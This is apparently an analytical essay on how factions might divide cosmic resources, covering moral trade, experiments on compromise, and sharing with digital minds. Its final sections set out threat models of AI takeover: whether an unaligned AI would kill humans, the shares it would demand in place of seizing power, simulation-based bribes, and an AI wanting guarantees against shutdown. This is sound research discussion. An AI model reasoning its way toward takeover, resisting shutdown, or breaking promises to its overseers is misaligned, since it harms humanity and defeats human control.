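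A separate doubt is whose choices are correlated with yours. In a numerical example from *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, there are a million beings, of whom 10,000 share your values. You can take $1 for your own values or have $3 divided equally among everyone's. Your choice raises the probability that another being makes the same choice by 0.002 if it shares your values and by 0.001 if it doesn't. Taking the dollar is then worth about $21 to your values, and sharing is worth about $30. Halving both increases leaves the ranking unchanged. But if only the increase for beings with different values is halved, sharing is worth about $15, which makes taking the dollar the better choice.

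DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that beings plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, an earlier forum post, accepts the theory but doubts that people have correlated counterparts with different values, or could find out what those counterparts want. Forethought's authors disagree about how closely a being's private wants are tied to how it makes decisions.

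How damaging this is depends on the private good. If an owner wants to spread her own culture or ideology, her closest counterparts probably want to spread the same one, so spreading it gives her evidence that they are helping her. If she wants luxuries only for herself, even an exact copy of her in another universe doesn't help her by buying its own luxuries, but it can still help by funding the shared good. This kind of cooperation therefore has the best chance when owners' private wants are purely selfish.

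If the world is large enough to contain infinitely many beings who make the same choice, the total they give is infinite whether each gives $1 or $2, so simple addition can't rank one choice above the other. Several theories of infinite value avoid this result, though none is fully satisfactory. The beings also have different options, so it may be unclear which of them count as cooperating.

Treutlein finds that the gains depend on how likely each being thinks it is that others have different values. In a two-sided example with square-root returns to resources, halving that probability cuts the gains to roughly a quarter. With logarithmic returns, the gains fall more slowly. Treutlein also shows that some members of the larger compromise can sometimes do better by leaving it and cooperating only with each other. Without contact, each being would have to guess which group the others had joined.

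### When private wants are not linear

With diminishing returns, spreading power without coordination can be worse than useless. In one of Forethought's models, N people share resources B, and each has value xᵃ + kgᵇ, with a and b between 0 and 1. The amount g that goes to the shared good satisfies

C × a(B − g)ᵃ⁻¹ = kb gᵇ⁻¹,

where C is 1 for a dictator, N¹⁻ᵃ for uncoordinated people and N⁻ᵃ for coordinated ones. A higher C means less for the shared good. Suppose both exponents are ½, k is 0.1 and there are 10,000 people. A dictator gives 1% of everything to the shared good, uncoordinated people give 0.0001%, and coordinated people give 99%.

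The dictator gives more than the 10,000 uncoordinated people because she soon runs short of valuable ways to use resources for herself. Each of them has far less and is still using it for things they badly want.

A dictator can even contribute more to the shared good than coordinated people would. Suppose the value each person gets from private use rises linearly up to one unit of resources and then stops rising, and the shared good is worth so little that even people acting together would satisfy their private wants first. The dictator uses one unit on herself and gives the rest to the shared good, while N coordinated people use N units on themselves. This difference hardly matters for the accessible universe if one star satisfies each person, because ten billion people would use one part in a trillion of the stars. They would put the rest into the shared good without any agreement, but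 private wants may never run out, which is why the free-rider problem is serious.

Coordination makes no difference if people spend a fixed fraction of their resources on each kind of good, as many now seem to. If everyone gives 5% to shared goods at any price, those goods get 5% whether a dictator controls all the resources, many people act separately, or everyone is bound by a perfect contract. Forethought shows how a person could come to behave like this. A selfish part of her values her spending on herself, x, at xᵃ, and a moral part values her own contribution to shared goods, g, at gᵇ, regardless of what others give. If the two parts reach a Nash bargain over her money, they maximise xᵃgᵇ, which splits her spending in the ratio a to b however rich she is. If the moral part's value is instead linear and the selfish part's logarithmic, the moral part's fraction grows as she gets richer.

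### Which good the owners would choose

The owners need a trade to fund shared goods only if their values partly overlap, since with identical values they would fund the same things anyway, and with nothing in common they would have nothing to fund together. Present agreement is a poor guide to which goods they might share. Forethought pointed out in 2025 that people with very different views all want health, wealth and autonomy, partly because these help with almost any goal. People who can already have as much of them as they like may agree on much less. Owners who do share some concern can still cooperate among themselves if their number exceeds their ratio of private to shared value.

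They may also settle on a narrower good than they could have had. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values a unit of resources at 1 if it goes to copies of herself, 0.01 if it benefits her nation and 0.0001 if it goes to a good that all 10 billion people value. One billion people share her nationalism. She prefers to cooperate with them, because for each unit she contributes she gets a value of 10⁹ × 0.01, or 10 million, compared with 10¹⁰ × 0.0001, or one million, from cooperating with everyone.

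If the world consists of ten such nations, the universal good gets nothing. The nations can't improve on this by bargaining, because each values its own good 100 times as much as the universal one and there are only ten of them. With 200 nations of 50 million people, the national good would be worth only 500,000 per unit, and everyone would do better if they all funded the universal one. Universal goods therefore do better in a world of many small groups than in a world of a few large blocs, as long as the small groups can all cooperate.

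Once cooperation works, how altruistic people are matters surprisingly little, provided their altruism is above a threshold. If everyone in the fuller model cared twice as much about the shared good, spending on it would rise only from $99 trillion to $99.75 trillion. If they cared slightly less than half as much, spending would fall to zero. Above that threshold, the outcome depends almost entirely on what the shared good is.

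The good they all value could be worthless or even bad. Forethought mentions people who cooperate to punish wrongdoers excessively, which it counts as bad, or to keep vast regions of space as nature reserves, which it counts as having no value. Private consumption would be a better use of those galaxies, because it has slight positive value. Forethought doesn't expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values are not directly opposed. But a milder failure seems likely enough, in which people agree to create happy beings much like themselves when other kinds of mind could get more joy or freedom from the same resources.

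Evidential cooperation might correct this bias by including aliens with very different bodies and histories, whose common ground with humans would have to be broader. But the civilisations that cooperate in this way might mostly value survival, growth and knowledge, because those values helped them last long enough to cooperate.

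## Experiments in which moral opponents trade or compromise

People who disagree about morality sometimes make deals, and researchers have asked ordinary people which deals they would accept and which compromises they think are best.

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ. A moral trade is pure if both parties think the result is morally better, and mixed otherwise, as when a vegetarian pays someone to give up meat. The definition excludes some deals that both sides approve of on moral grounds, such as two charities swapping a car for a website redesign. That swap is possible because the charities need different things, whether or not their directors agree about ethics.

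### A vegetarian, a donor and a dispute about guns

In Ord's first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering and gives about $100 a year to poverty charities. Paul gives 10% of his income to help the world's poor. He thinks animals don't matter morally, but he wouldn't much mind giving up meat. They agree that he will be a vegetarian for as long as she gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering, and Paul gets several hundred dollars a year to the poor by changing his diet. The trade works even if neither has concave values, because each can supply something the other wants at little sacrifice, as with the factions that swap planets for stars.

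His second example is harder because the two parties want opposite things. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity fighting a gun control bill, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a charity supporting it. An onlooker points out that the gifts would cancel each other, so they give the money to Oxfam instead, which they both like.

This deal can work even when the two donors plan to give different amounts or disagree about how effective each side's campaigners are. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, each donor could redirect $1,000 to Oxfam, and he could still give $9,000 to gun control. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each values the two $1,000 campaign gifts together as a net $500 for their own campaign. The deal sends $2,000 to Oxfam instead, so both should accept if a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter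 as much good as a dollar for their own campaign. Even someone who thinks the other side's money achieves nothing should accept if a dollar for Oxfam does more than half as much good, because the deal replaces $1,000 for their campaign with $2,000 for Oxfam.

Factions with opposed aims can therefore gain from a shared good more easily than factions that are indifferent to each other. The galaxy owner who valued her own copies a thousand times as much as the shared good needed more than a thousand participants, because other people's copies were worth nothing to her. But suppose two equal factions each think the other's use of a galaxy is exactly as bad as their own is good. An even split is then worth zero to both, so both prefer any use of the galaxies that they both value even slightly. If the other side's use is only a fraction s as bad as one's own is good, an even split is worth (1 −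 s)/2 of the maximum to each side, and both gain from a hybrid that gives each more than that. Indifferent factions would need more than half.

Sometimes no single option is better for both sides than acting separately. Ord imagines two people who could get much more done by working on the same project, but each would slightly rather work alone on their own project than join the other's. Suppose each values working alone at 5, joint work on their own project at 12 and joint work on the other's at 4. If they toss a coin to choose the project, each has an expected value of 8. They could also pick one project and have its owner redirect some of her donations to the other person's favourite charity. Ord expects this to work better than the coin toss in most cases.

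### Trusting a moral opponent

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle to moral trade is a lack of trust. Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, and he can't see her bank account. Ord calls this a problem of factual trust. They can reduce it by showing each other receipts, or by each putting down a deposit that they lose if they cheat. If the deal renews every year, both also have a reason to keep it going.

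Paul must also trust that Victoria wouldn't have increased her donations anyway, and she must trust that he wasn't about to give up meat. Ord calls this counterfactual trust. A shopper doesn't need it, because the greengrocer was never going to give the vegetables away. Contract law doesn't solve this problem, and Paul himself may not know what he would have been eating in five years' time. Ord thinks the problem is smallest when a deal lasts a year or less and the parties are friends or known to be honest. Factions dividing galaxies for billions of years would have neither advantage, even if their contracts were unbreakable.

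A party's moral view also affects how far others can trust it. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, keeping one's side of a deal is wrong if nothing enforces it and breaking it would not harm one's reputation. Someone who thinks breaking a promise is wrong in itself is a safer partner. Total utilitarians are consequentialists, so a satiable faction that gives them 20 billion galaxies in return for future protection has good reason to insist on a binding contract.

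Moral trade can also reward bad behaviour. A person who thinks animals have no moral value might start eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop. Ord accepts that this could use up much of the gain in some areas, but he thinks it won't make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers did harm. That may be too optimistic, because one buyer can gain from her own offer even if the general habit of paying people encourages many others to behave badly.

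### Votes, donations and rainforest

Websites arranged moral trades during the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004 by pairing voters in different states. In 2000, a supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely fought state would vote for Al Gore, and a Gore supporter in a safe state would vote for Nader. Nader got just as many votes towards the 5% he needed for federal funding, and Gore got a vote where it might change the result. Several sites closed because their owners feared prosecution, but a federal appeals court later ruled that honest vote swapping without payment was legal.

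Ord also describes Repledge, a 2012 website that would have applied Rebecca and Christopher's deal on a large scale. It was meant to collect donations from Democrats and Republicans, send matched amounts to charity and pass the surplus to whichever party had raised more. Accounts differ on why it never ran. Ord reports that the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on the founder's request for advice, and he presumes that legal doubts closed the site. Pelc, in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, an early draft from January 2025, writes that the commission eventually approved the plan but the founder lacked the roughly $2 million needed to run it.

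In a 1987 debt-for-nature swap, the environmental charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia established protected areas in the Amazon. More than 140 such swaps have followed. Pelc, a political scientist at Oxford, counts them as moral trades in which both sides value the forest but one would give up more to keep it. He interprets the Amazon Fund, through which Norway and other rich countries pay to reduce deforestation in Brazil, in the same way.

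Whether these deals meet Ord's definition depends on why the two sides would give up different amounts. If Bolivia cared about the forest as much as the charity did, and needed the debt relief only because it was poor, the deal depended on a difference in wealth, not in moral views. Pelc traces Brazil's position partly to its lower development, and he expects countries' willingness to exchange forest for money to converge as their incomes do. This resembles Forethought's worry about trade between very rich people, because once the poorer side has met its urgent needs, the richer side has less to offer.

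### Would Americans take the deal?

Pelc tested versions of the deal over guns on more than 4,300 Americans before the presidential election of November 2024. In the first experiment, 2,244 people imagined that they had $100 for a political cause and that someone else planned to give $100 to the opposite one. The causes were Democratic and Republican for half of them, and pro-choice and pro-life for the other half. Under the deal, both people would instead give their money to a charity that the respondent had picked from a children's hospital, an animal shelter and a conservation group. Pelc chose these three because a national survey had found that views on health, animal welfare and conservation were only weakly related to party. Among the people asked about parties, 86.2% found the deal acceptable, compared with 73% of those asked about abortion.

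Respondents also named their main reservation about the deal.

| Main reservation | Party donations | Abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor may not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| People should not make deals over moral or political beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| My side uses donations more effectively | 12% | 14% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| None of these | 43% | 34% |

Distrust was the most common reservation on both issues, and an enforceable contract would address it. But a contract would not answer the objection of people who think such deals are wrong or a betrayal, who made up 18% of those asked about parties and 29% of those asked about abortion. If views about space turn out to be more like views about abortion, perhaps because some people regard untouched galaxies as sacred, much of the resistance will remain even if contracts are unbreakable.

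Some respondents had first read a short text about logrolling, in which members of Congress trade votes on each other's bills. Reading it made people significantly less willing to accept a moral trade, although Pelc had expected it to make such trades seem normal. The effect was clear among those whose answers to a set of moral questions leaned towards fixed duties, such as never lying. Pelc found no effect among people who leaned towards judging acts by their consequences, but there were too few of them to rule out an effect of the same size.

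Pelc meant the second experiment as a harder test. He ran it from 1 to 4 November, just before the election, with 2,139 people who identified as Democrats or Republicans. The alternative was public park conservation, a cause he thought few people would feel strongly about. The partner, Alex, was either a moderate or a strongly committed supporter of the other party. Just over 83% of participants accepted, with rates of 88% among moderate partisans and 78% among strong ones. Alex's level of commitment made almost no difference to whether participants accepted.

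Pelc had expected people to be keener on the deal when their opponent was more committed, because it would stop a donation that meant more to the other side. But his own model gives no reason to expect this. In it, a person who gives D dollars to her party while her opponent gives E dollars to the other party gets

γD − γE + α(200 − D − E),

where γ is the strength of her partisan feeling and α is how much she values a dollar for the parks. If both give $100 to their parties, she gets 0. If both redirect the money, she gets 200α. Neither figure depends on her opponent's feelings, or even on her own. Her own feelings matter only to the temptation to cheat. If she gives to her party while Alex pays for parks, she gets 100γ + 100α, which is more than 200α whenever γ is greater than α. A strong partisan therefore has more reason to break the deal but no less reason to sign one that binds both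 sides. The gap of ten points between strong and moderate partisans must come from something else, such as distrust or a belief that their own party spends money better.

In the first experiment too, people with strong views liked the deal less, rating it 6.48 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 7.16 for the rest. Other traits had weaker or less consistent effects. Consequentialists were slightly more willing to trade in the first experiment, though many researchers would not count the difference as statistically significant, and no more willing in the second. Left-right ideology made no difference in the first. Atheists were more willing in both, but the difference was statistically significant only in the second. In that experiment, believers were also less willing the more their religion mattered to them. Pelc writes in his introduction that consequentialists are significantly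 more open to moral trade and conservatives significantly less so, but the results he reports don't support either claim.

The acceptance rates probably overstate how many people would make a real sacrifice. The money was imaginary, and many people would rather give $100 to a children's hospital than to a political party. Those people could accept the deal without giving anything up, and Taylor would be paying for something that would have happened anyway, which is Ord's problem of counterfactual trust. Pelc reports no comparison group whose members could redirect their own $100 without a deal. The 78% figure for strong partisans probably predicts donors' behavior better, since they are the most likely to give to a party.

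Still, a large majority did not refuse on principle to deal with a moral opponent, which dividing galaxies by trade would require. We know much less about what the same people would do with a great fortune. Someone who redirects $100 keeps her vote, her other savings and the chance to donate next year, whereas a faction that trades away its galaxies may have no second chance. The respondents were also not rich enough to have satisfied their concave wants, so their answers can't show whether wealth would make their preferences linear.

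Pelc also tested whether trading makes opponents more tolerant. Half of the second sample answered questions about the other party before considering the deal, and half answered them after learning that Alex had agreed to it. Those asked afterward were slightly more tolerant, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pelc presented a revised version of the paper, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, at Nuffield College, Oxford, in February 2026, and it has apparently not yet been published in a journal. In its abstract he is more hopeful, suggesting that moral trade may itself foster political tolerance. He still describes two experiments on 4,300 people, so the change probably reflects a new analysis of the same answers.

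### Which compromise do people think is best?

People's willingness to make a deal doesn't show which deals they would consider good compromises. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked American adults to advise an imaginary health department. Each scenario had three groups of equal size and three proposals to shorten waits for appointments, cut travel times, lengthen lives or lower the cost of a medical visit. Participants chose the proposal they considered the "best compromise".

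The researchers looked for scenarios in which the proposal with the largest sum of benefits did not have the largest Nash product. In one, a proposal saves two groups $101 each per visit and the third group $1, while another saves all three groups $51 each. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

Most participants preferred the proposal with the larger product. Among those who saw charts of the proposals, between 67% and 76% chose it, depending on the type of chart, and between 11% and 18% chose the one with the larger sum. Most chose the larger product even when the chart showed the sum as an area, which might have favoured the larger sum. With numbers alone, 54% chose the larger product and 17% the larger sum. But people seem to have found the bare numbers difficult, since only 42% of those without charts picked a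 proposal that was best by both rules, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

In the main set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, so the two rules could strictly disagree only when 51 for everyone competed with 101 for two groups and 1 for the third. In that case, people who like equal shares would make the same choice as people who like the Nash product. Moore and colleagues got similar results with randomly chosen amounts. They also tested scenarios where the Nash product disagreed with a rule that helps the worst-off group as much as possible, or with a sum with a penalty for inequality, and found that participants preferred the Nash product to each. A preference for equal shares therefore probably doesn't fully explain participants' choices.

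Someone who maximises total welfare could also choose $51 for everyone if she thinks money has diminishing returns. If welfare rises with the square root of money, the equal proposal produces total welfare of 21.4 and the unequal one 21.1. With logarithmic returns, maximising the sum of welfare is the same as maximising the product of the benefits, as Moore and colleagues note. The experiment therefore can't easily distinguish a belief in bargaining from a belief that value is concave in resources. Extra years of life are a better test than dollars, since their value is closer to linear, but the main results combine all four kinds of benefit.

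This limits what we can learn from the study about dividing the accessible universe. If people's judgements about clinics carried over, people would favour the Nash division between a linear faction and a square-root one, which gives the square-root faction a third of the resources. But the participants compared dollars with dollars and minutes with minutes, whereas factions may have no common unit of value. The participants also judged as outsiders with nothing to gain, while a faction may find a rule fair only when the rule benefits it.

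These rules may rarely give different results. Moore and colleagues applied both to three existing data sets on moral and social judgements, and the results differed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases in one, 3 of 291 in another and 89 of 12,600 in the third. Conflicts between a satiable faction and a linear one would add few more such cases, since either rule gives both factions nearly everything they want.

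Moore and colleagues also gave the scenarios to language models, describing the calculations in words instead of charts. GPT-4, the best of the models tested, favoured the Nash product even more strongly than people did. But in the main set of scenarios where both rules agreed on the best proposal, it beat guessing only when its instructions described how to calculate the product. It did better when the amounts were random. Claude 3 performed about as well as GPT-4, and smaller models were closer to chance. These results are dated, since the models are from 2024 or earlier and are several generations old. Even recent results of this kind would be of limited use here, because GPT-4 was choosing between benefits for three groups of people and had no stake of its own. Its answers are therefore no evidence of what an AI system would accept in a bargain over resources it wanted for itself.

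## Humans share resources with digital minds or a more powerful AI

Some of the factions that divide space may be software. People might want to share resources with digital minds because their lives would matter morally. People might also have to deal with an AI system powerful enough to take everything.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) assume that suitably built software could be conscious and have better or worse lives. They ask how people should divide resources with super-beneficiaries, their term for beings that turn resources into wellbeing with superhuman efficiency.

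### Minds that get more from the same resources

Digital minds could become super-beneficiaries in several ways. The simplest is that they may need fewer resources to stay alive. If the energy that sustains one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Computer hardware also works much faster than neurons, so a digital mind might experience thousands of years in one calendar year.

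Digital minds could also feel stronger pleasures than humans do. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures because an animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, but can't gain nearly as much from a single meal. Designers of digital minds could make pleasures as intense as the worst pains and leave out the boredom that weakens human pleasures over time.

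Value can be linear in resources however efficiently each mind turns resources into value. Someone could design a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist, and it would already be satisfied. But a total utilitarian who thinks satisfied wishes are good can always make another such mind, so the utilitarian's value is still linear in resources. The value of a single digital mind could also be nearly linear up to a point. Doubling its hardware might double its speed, and so the amount of life it gets in a year, until the hardware approaches physical limits and each further gain in speed takes many more resources.

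### Two million galaxies for humans

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide all resources:

- Humans get 100%.
- Super-beneficiaries get 100%.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

For a total utilitarian, giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources and humans the rest is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think that, from an ordinary human point of view, the same split may be at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the economy many orders of magnitude larger.

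The human figure depends on that growth. A ten-thousandth of a $100 trillion economy, shared among 10 billion people, is one dollar each, but a ten-thousandth of the accessible universe is two million galaxies. If humans' values are satiable with a half-value point of one star, that gives them practically everything they could want. They would still get at least 90% of their maximum with any half-value point below about 220,000 galaxies. If their values are logarithmic, they get 82% of their maximum, and if their values follow a square root, they get 1%.

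Both sides also have reason to agree on this split before they know who will be in charge, just as rival factions have reason to bargain before a winner-take-all contest.

Some people would object that nobody has a reason to create super-beneficiaries. On a strict person-affecting view, morality is about benefiting people who exist or will exist anyway, and the happiness a new person would have is no reason to create them. If new digital minds would have claims on resources that existing people need, this view counts against creating them. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the strict view also gives people no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, which most people can't accept. They find it more plausible to set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if super-beneficiaries would probably make better use of those resources.

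### A share for humanity or a share for each mind

Keeping the 0.01% may be harder than agreeing on it. Many people want a universal basic income if AI takes their jobs, and digital minds with the same moral status as humans would have at least as strong a claim to one.

If the whole accessible universe were divided equally among all minds, each share would be generous for a long time. Even with 10³² minds in total, ten billion humans would together get a whole star. But if digital minds multiply until each has only just enough to survive, an equal share will be too small to keep a human alive, however many galaxies there are. Humans would do even worse if resources went wherever they would sustain the most life, since the same amount might sustain a digital mind for a year but a human for only a day.

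A fixed share for humanity as a group avoids this problem, because it doesn't shrink as digital minds multiply. But digital minds would soon be the great majority of voters and could abolish it. Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider limits on reproduction and voting. They argue that people would accept such limits for themselves if anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Under a limit on voting, someone who copied herself might have to share her one vote with her copies.

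Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect the human share. This looks like manufacturing consent, and many people would object to parents who engineered their children's wishes this way. They point out two differences. Programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default to preserve. Programmers might also be able to add a wish to respect humans without causing the inner conflict that an engineered child could suffer.

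It could also be hard to decide who counts as human. Shulman and Bostrom endorse the principle that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Under that principle, an exact software copy of a person could claim part of the human share, and people who copied themselves freely could use up the whole share.

### Why an indifferent AI might take the last star

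The harder case is an AI that values resources linearly and can take everything without anyone's agreement. If it left people one star, they would have half of everything a common-sense utopian could want, and the AI would lose 10⁻²² of its maximum value. But humans may be unable to win a contest or do any damage, which would leave them with nothing to bargain with.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that an AI with no concern for people would kill them. It could use the energy in living things as well as the sun's far larger supply, and it would gain from burning the biosphere whenever that yields more energy than it takes to collect. Even if it ignored the biosphere, it could kill everyone by enclosing the sun to collect its light, because the Earth would freeze.

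Soares argues that being useful might not be enough for people to survive, because a sufficiently capable AI could take them apart and use the matter to build a better trading partner. The number of horses fell sharply after cars replaced them, and those that remain are kept largely because some people like horses.

### The price of sparing people

In a comment on Soares's post, Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. Even a trillionth of the accessible universe is ten billion stars, far more than the one star people would keep.

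An AI that spared humans would lose resources mostly through delay. If it builds industry as fast as it can, it will ruin the climate and kill many people as a side effect. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow it down by closer to a month than a year. At Ord's rate of three galaxies becoming unreachable each year, a month's delay would lose the AI a quarter of a galaxy, or about 125 billion stars. It would lose as much in every 20 microseconds of delay as it would by leaving humans the Sun.

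An AI that spares humans also risks facing a rival, because people who have built one superintelligent AI might build another. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill them than to watch them well enough to prevent this. Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources on defence and cut the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion. For an AI that values resources linearly, though, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing half the universe is as bad as losing ten galaxies for certain, or 40 times as bad as a month's delay. The defences would have to reduce the chance to considerably below one in a billion before the risk stopped mattering to such an AI.

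An AI could lose much more by sparing people if several AI systems are fighting each other. Christiano thinks this is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. A delay of a few days hardly changes what all the AIs together can reach, but it might let one take resources from another. An AI that lost 1% of the accessible universe in this way would lose 800 million times as much as it would from a month's delay without a rival. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, an AI would lose less by sparing people.

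### What slight concern would have to be like

Christiano argues that, without a war, keeping humans alive would take so little of an AI's resources that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide what it does. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on the environment, on the good treatment of fictional characters and on gods they doubt exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and thinks it could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it in many ways.

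Whether an AI with a little concern for people spares them depends on how that concern scales with the resources they use. Suppose the AI values the whole accessible universe at 1 if it can use all of it for its main aim, and values the survival of humanity on one star at w. A month's delay reduces the value of the universe to it by 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹, or about one part in 80 billion, so it spares people if w is larger than that. But suppose its concern for people is linear, so that it values any star people use at a thousandth of a star it uses itself. Then humanity's star is worth 10⁻²⁵ to it, less than if it used the star itself, and it leaves people nothing. For the same reason, the dictator in Forethought's model never buys the shared good.

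The human examples fit the favourable version fairly well. Someone who wants to save a species usually wants some of it to survive, and doesn't compare every acre of habitat with the best alternative use of the land. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expects it to make an improved imitation rather than keep the people who exist. He compares this to conservationists who preserve nature but redesign it to remove the suffering. He also thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as making it fully share human values.

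Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, at first gave a 50% chance that an AI that took over against human wishes would kill more than 99% of people. He later edited his comment and lowered this to perhaps 20%, with a 40% chance that it would kill more than half. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) also concludes that large fractions of humanity would die but that literal extinction is unlikely. It calls the subject very speculative, and these figures are judgements rather than the results of any model.

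The dispute matters most to people with satiable values. A total utilitarian would see leaving humanity with only one star as an almost complete loss. Soares says he has thought little about the question because he cares mainly about what happens to the rest of the universe.

### A payment from worlds where people win

Humans who have lost control might still survive if someone else rewards the AI for sparing them. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes that the reward come from people who succeed in building an AI that shares their values. Those people would later run many simulations of societies about to build advanced AI, each convincing enough that an AI inside it couldn't tell it from reality.

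If an AI takes over in one of these simulations, the people running the simulation watch what it does. They reward it with ten real planets if it leaves the humans unharmed and changes its own code to guarantee their freedom on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it harms the humans instead, it can expect at most a computer to run on.

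Suppose an AI with linear aims assigns probability p to being in such a simulation. By sparing people, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. It should therefore spare them if 10p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is above about 9%.

Delay increases the compensation an AI would want here too. Allowing for aliens who may be expanding towards the same galaxies, Matolcsi calculates that a year's delay would lose at most a hundred-millionth of the reachable resources, or 200 galaxies. An AI that thinks it has a 10% chance of being in a simulation would want more than 1,800 galaxies in return, slightly under a ten-millionth of the total. Matolcsi believes enough people now care about the survival of their friends and families to make compensation of roughly this size possible.

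On a satiable view, this arrangement is a gain even though people give up ten planets to save one. If people win control half the time and otherwise get nothing, the expected value is 50% of the maximum. If the AI leaves them one star whenever they lose, it rises to almost 75%. A total utilitarian who made the same trade would only lose planets. The structure is the same as in Dai's bet on the size of the universe, except that there is no contract.

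Some readers of the proposal worry about the lack of a contract. One compared a promise to pay the AI to a child's vow to spend all his adult wealth on comic books and toys, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honour a promise to spend one hundred-millionth of his money on toys. One reply was that people now have steeply diminishing returns to money partly because they use it as a means to other things, whereas future utilitarians would spend it directly on what they ultimately value and so would miss a hundred-millionth much more. For the same reason, rich people may run out of concave wants.

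Soares doubts that the winners would have enough resources to offer. Under one interpretation of quantum mechanics, history splits at each quantum event so that every possible outcome happens in some version. Suppose people win in only one version out of 2⁷⁵, the odds of 75 coin tosses all coming up heads. There would be about 4 × 10²² losing worlds for each winning one, but only 10²² stars in the winning one, so the winners couldn't offer even one star per losing world. Humans in versions of history that split off long ago may have won more often, but they would have a vast number of other doomed populations to save. AIs in other worlds might also offer resources for the same planets.

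Greenblatt and Matolcsi think Soares's figure of 2⁷⁵ is far too high. They argue that tiny random events decide who is born, so if one safety researcher's existence changes the chance of success by even one in ten billion, success can't be as rare as the figure implies. Soares agreed that 75 coin tosses would very probably have been enough for success fifty years ago. His best guess in 2024 was that, if humanity was already doomed, they were no longer enough. He thinks it more likely that aliens would buy stored copies of people's minds from the AI.

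An AI could also run its own simulations that reward young AIs for ignoring humans. Matolcsi replies that this AI would have to offer larger rewards than people who are willing to give up several planets to gain one, and that an AI with linear aims would refuse to do that.

### When people hold the power

Suppose people are in control and want an AI system to cooperate, but the AI could try to seize the whole accessible universe. It would succeed with some probability and get nothing if it failed. The smallest certain share it would accept instead depends on how its value scales with resources.

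| Chance that the takeover succeeds | Linear AI | Square-root AI | Satiable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 million galaxies | 2 million galaxies | A hundredth of a star |
| 10% | 2 billion galaxies | 200 million galaxies | A ninth of a star |
| 50% | 10 billion galaxies | 5 billion galaxies | One star |

How much people mind giving up resources depends on their own values. People with common-sense ideals could give a linear AI ten billion galaxies and lose almost nothing they want. Total utilitarians would lose half their maximum value by doing the same, unless the AI used its galaxies for something they also valued. Both groups would lose little by sharing with a satiable AI.

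Matolcsi proposes a more ambitious bargain for an AI that wants only to survive, protect its reward signal or finish some limited task. If such an AI takes over in a simulation and then hands power to a successor that shares human values, the people running the simulation guarantee its survival. If it keeps power but spares the humans, they give it a 50% chance of survival. If it harms them unnecessarily, it gets at most a 25% chance.

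Suppose an AI that cares only about survival thinks there is a 10% chance that it is in a simulation. Suppose also that handing over power, instead of merely sparing people, would raise its overall chance of survival by five percentage points before counting any added risk in the real world. It should then hand over power if doing so would lower its chance of survival in the real world by less than about 5.6 points. No reward would persuade a linear AI with the same beliefs, because it would lose almost the whole universe in the 90% of cases where its world is real, and even gaining another whole universe in the other 10% wouldn't make up for that.

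A satiable AI may still be hard to reassure. If it would get half its maximum value from one star and already owns half of the accessible universe, the other half would add only 10⁻²² of its maximum value. A one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything would matter ten trillion times as much. Such an AI would have little interest in extra galaxies but would want very strong guarantees that nobody would shut it down. If it held power itself, it would lose almost nothing by leaving people alone, but even a slight chance that they would build a rival could lead it to kill them.

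### Whether an AI would keep its side

These agreements depend on both sides keeping their word. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* (If Anyone Builds It), written by researchers at MIRI, considers a young AI that people could still shut down. In the scenario, these people offer to let the AI become superintelligent if it promises to spend a significant fraction of the universe on a future they would consider wonderful.

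The MIRI researchers assume that the AI is indifferent to human preferences and always has a better use for resources than keeping a promise. They think human honour is a peculiar product of evolution that AI training is unlikely to reproduce. Once the AI is superintelligent, nobody can punish it for breaking a promise, so it has no practical reason to keep one either.

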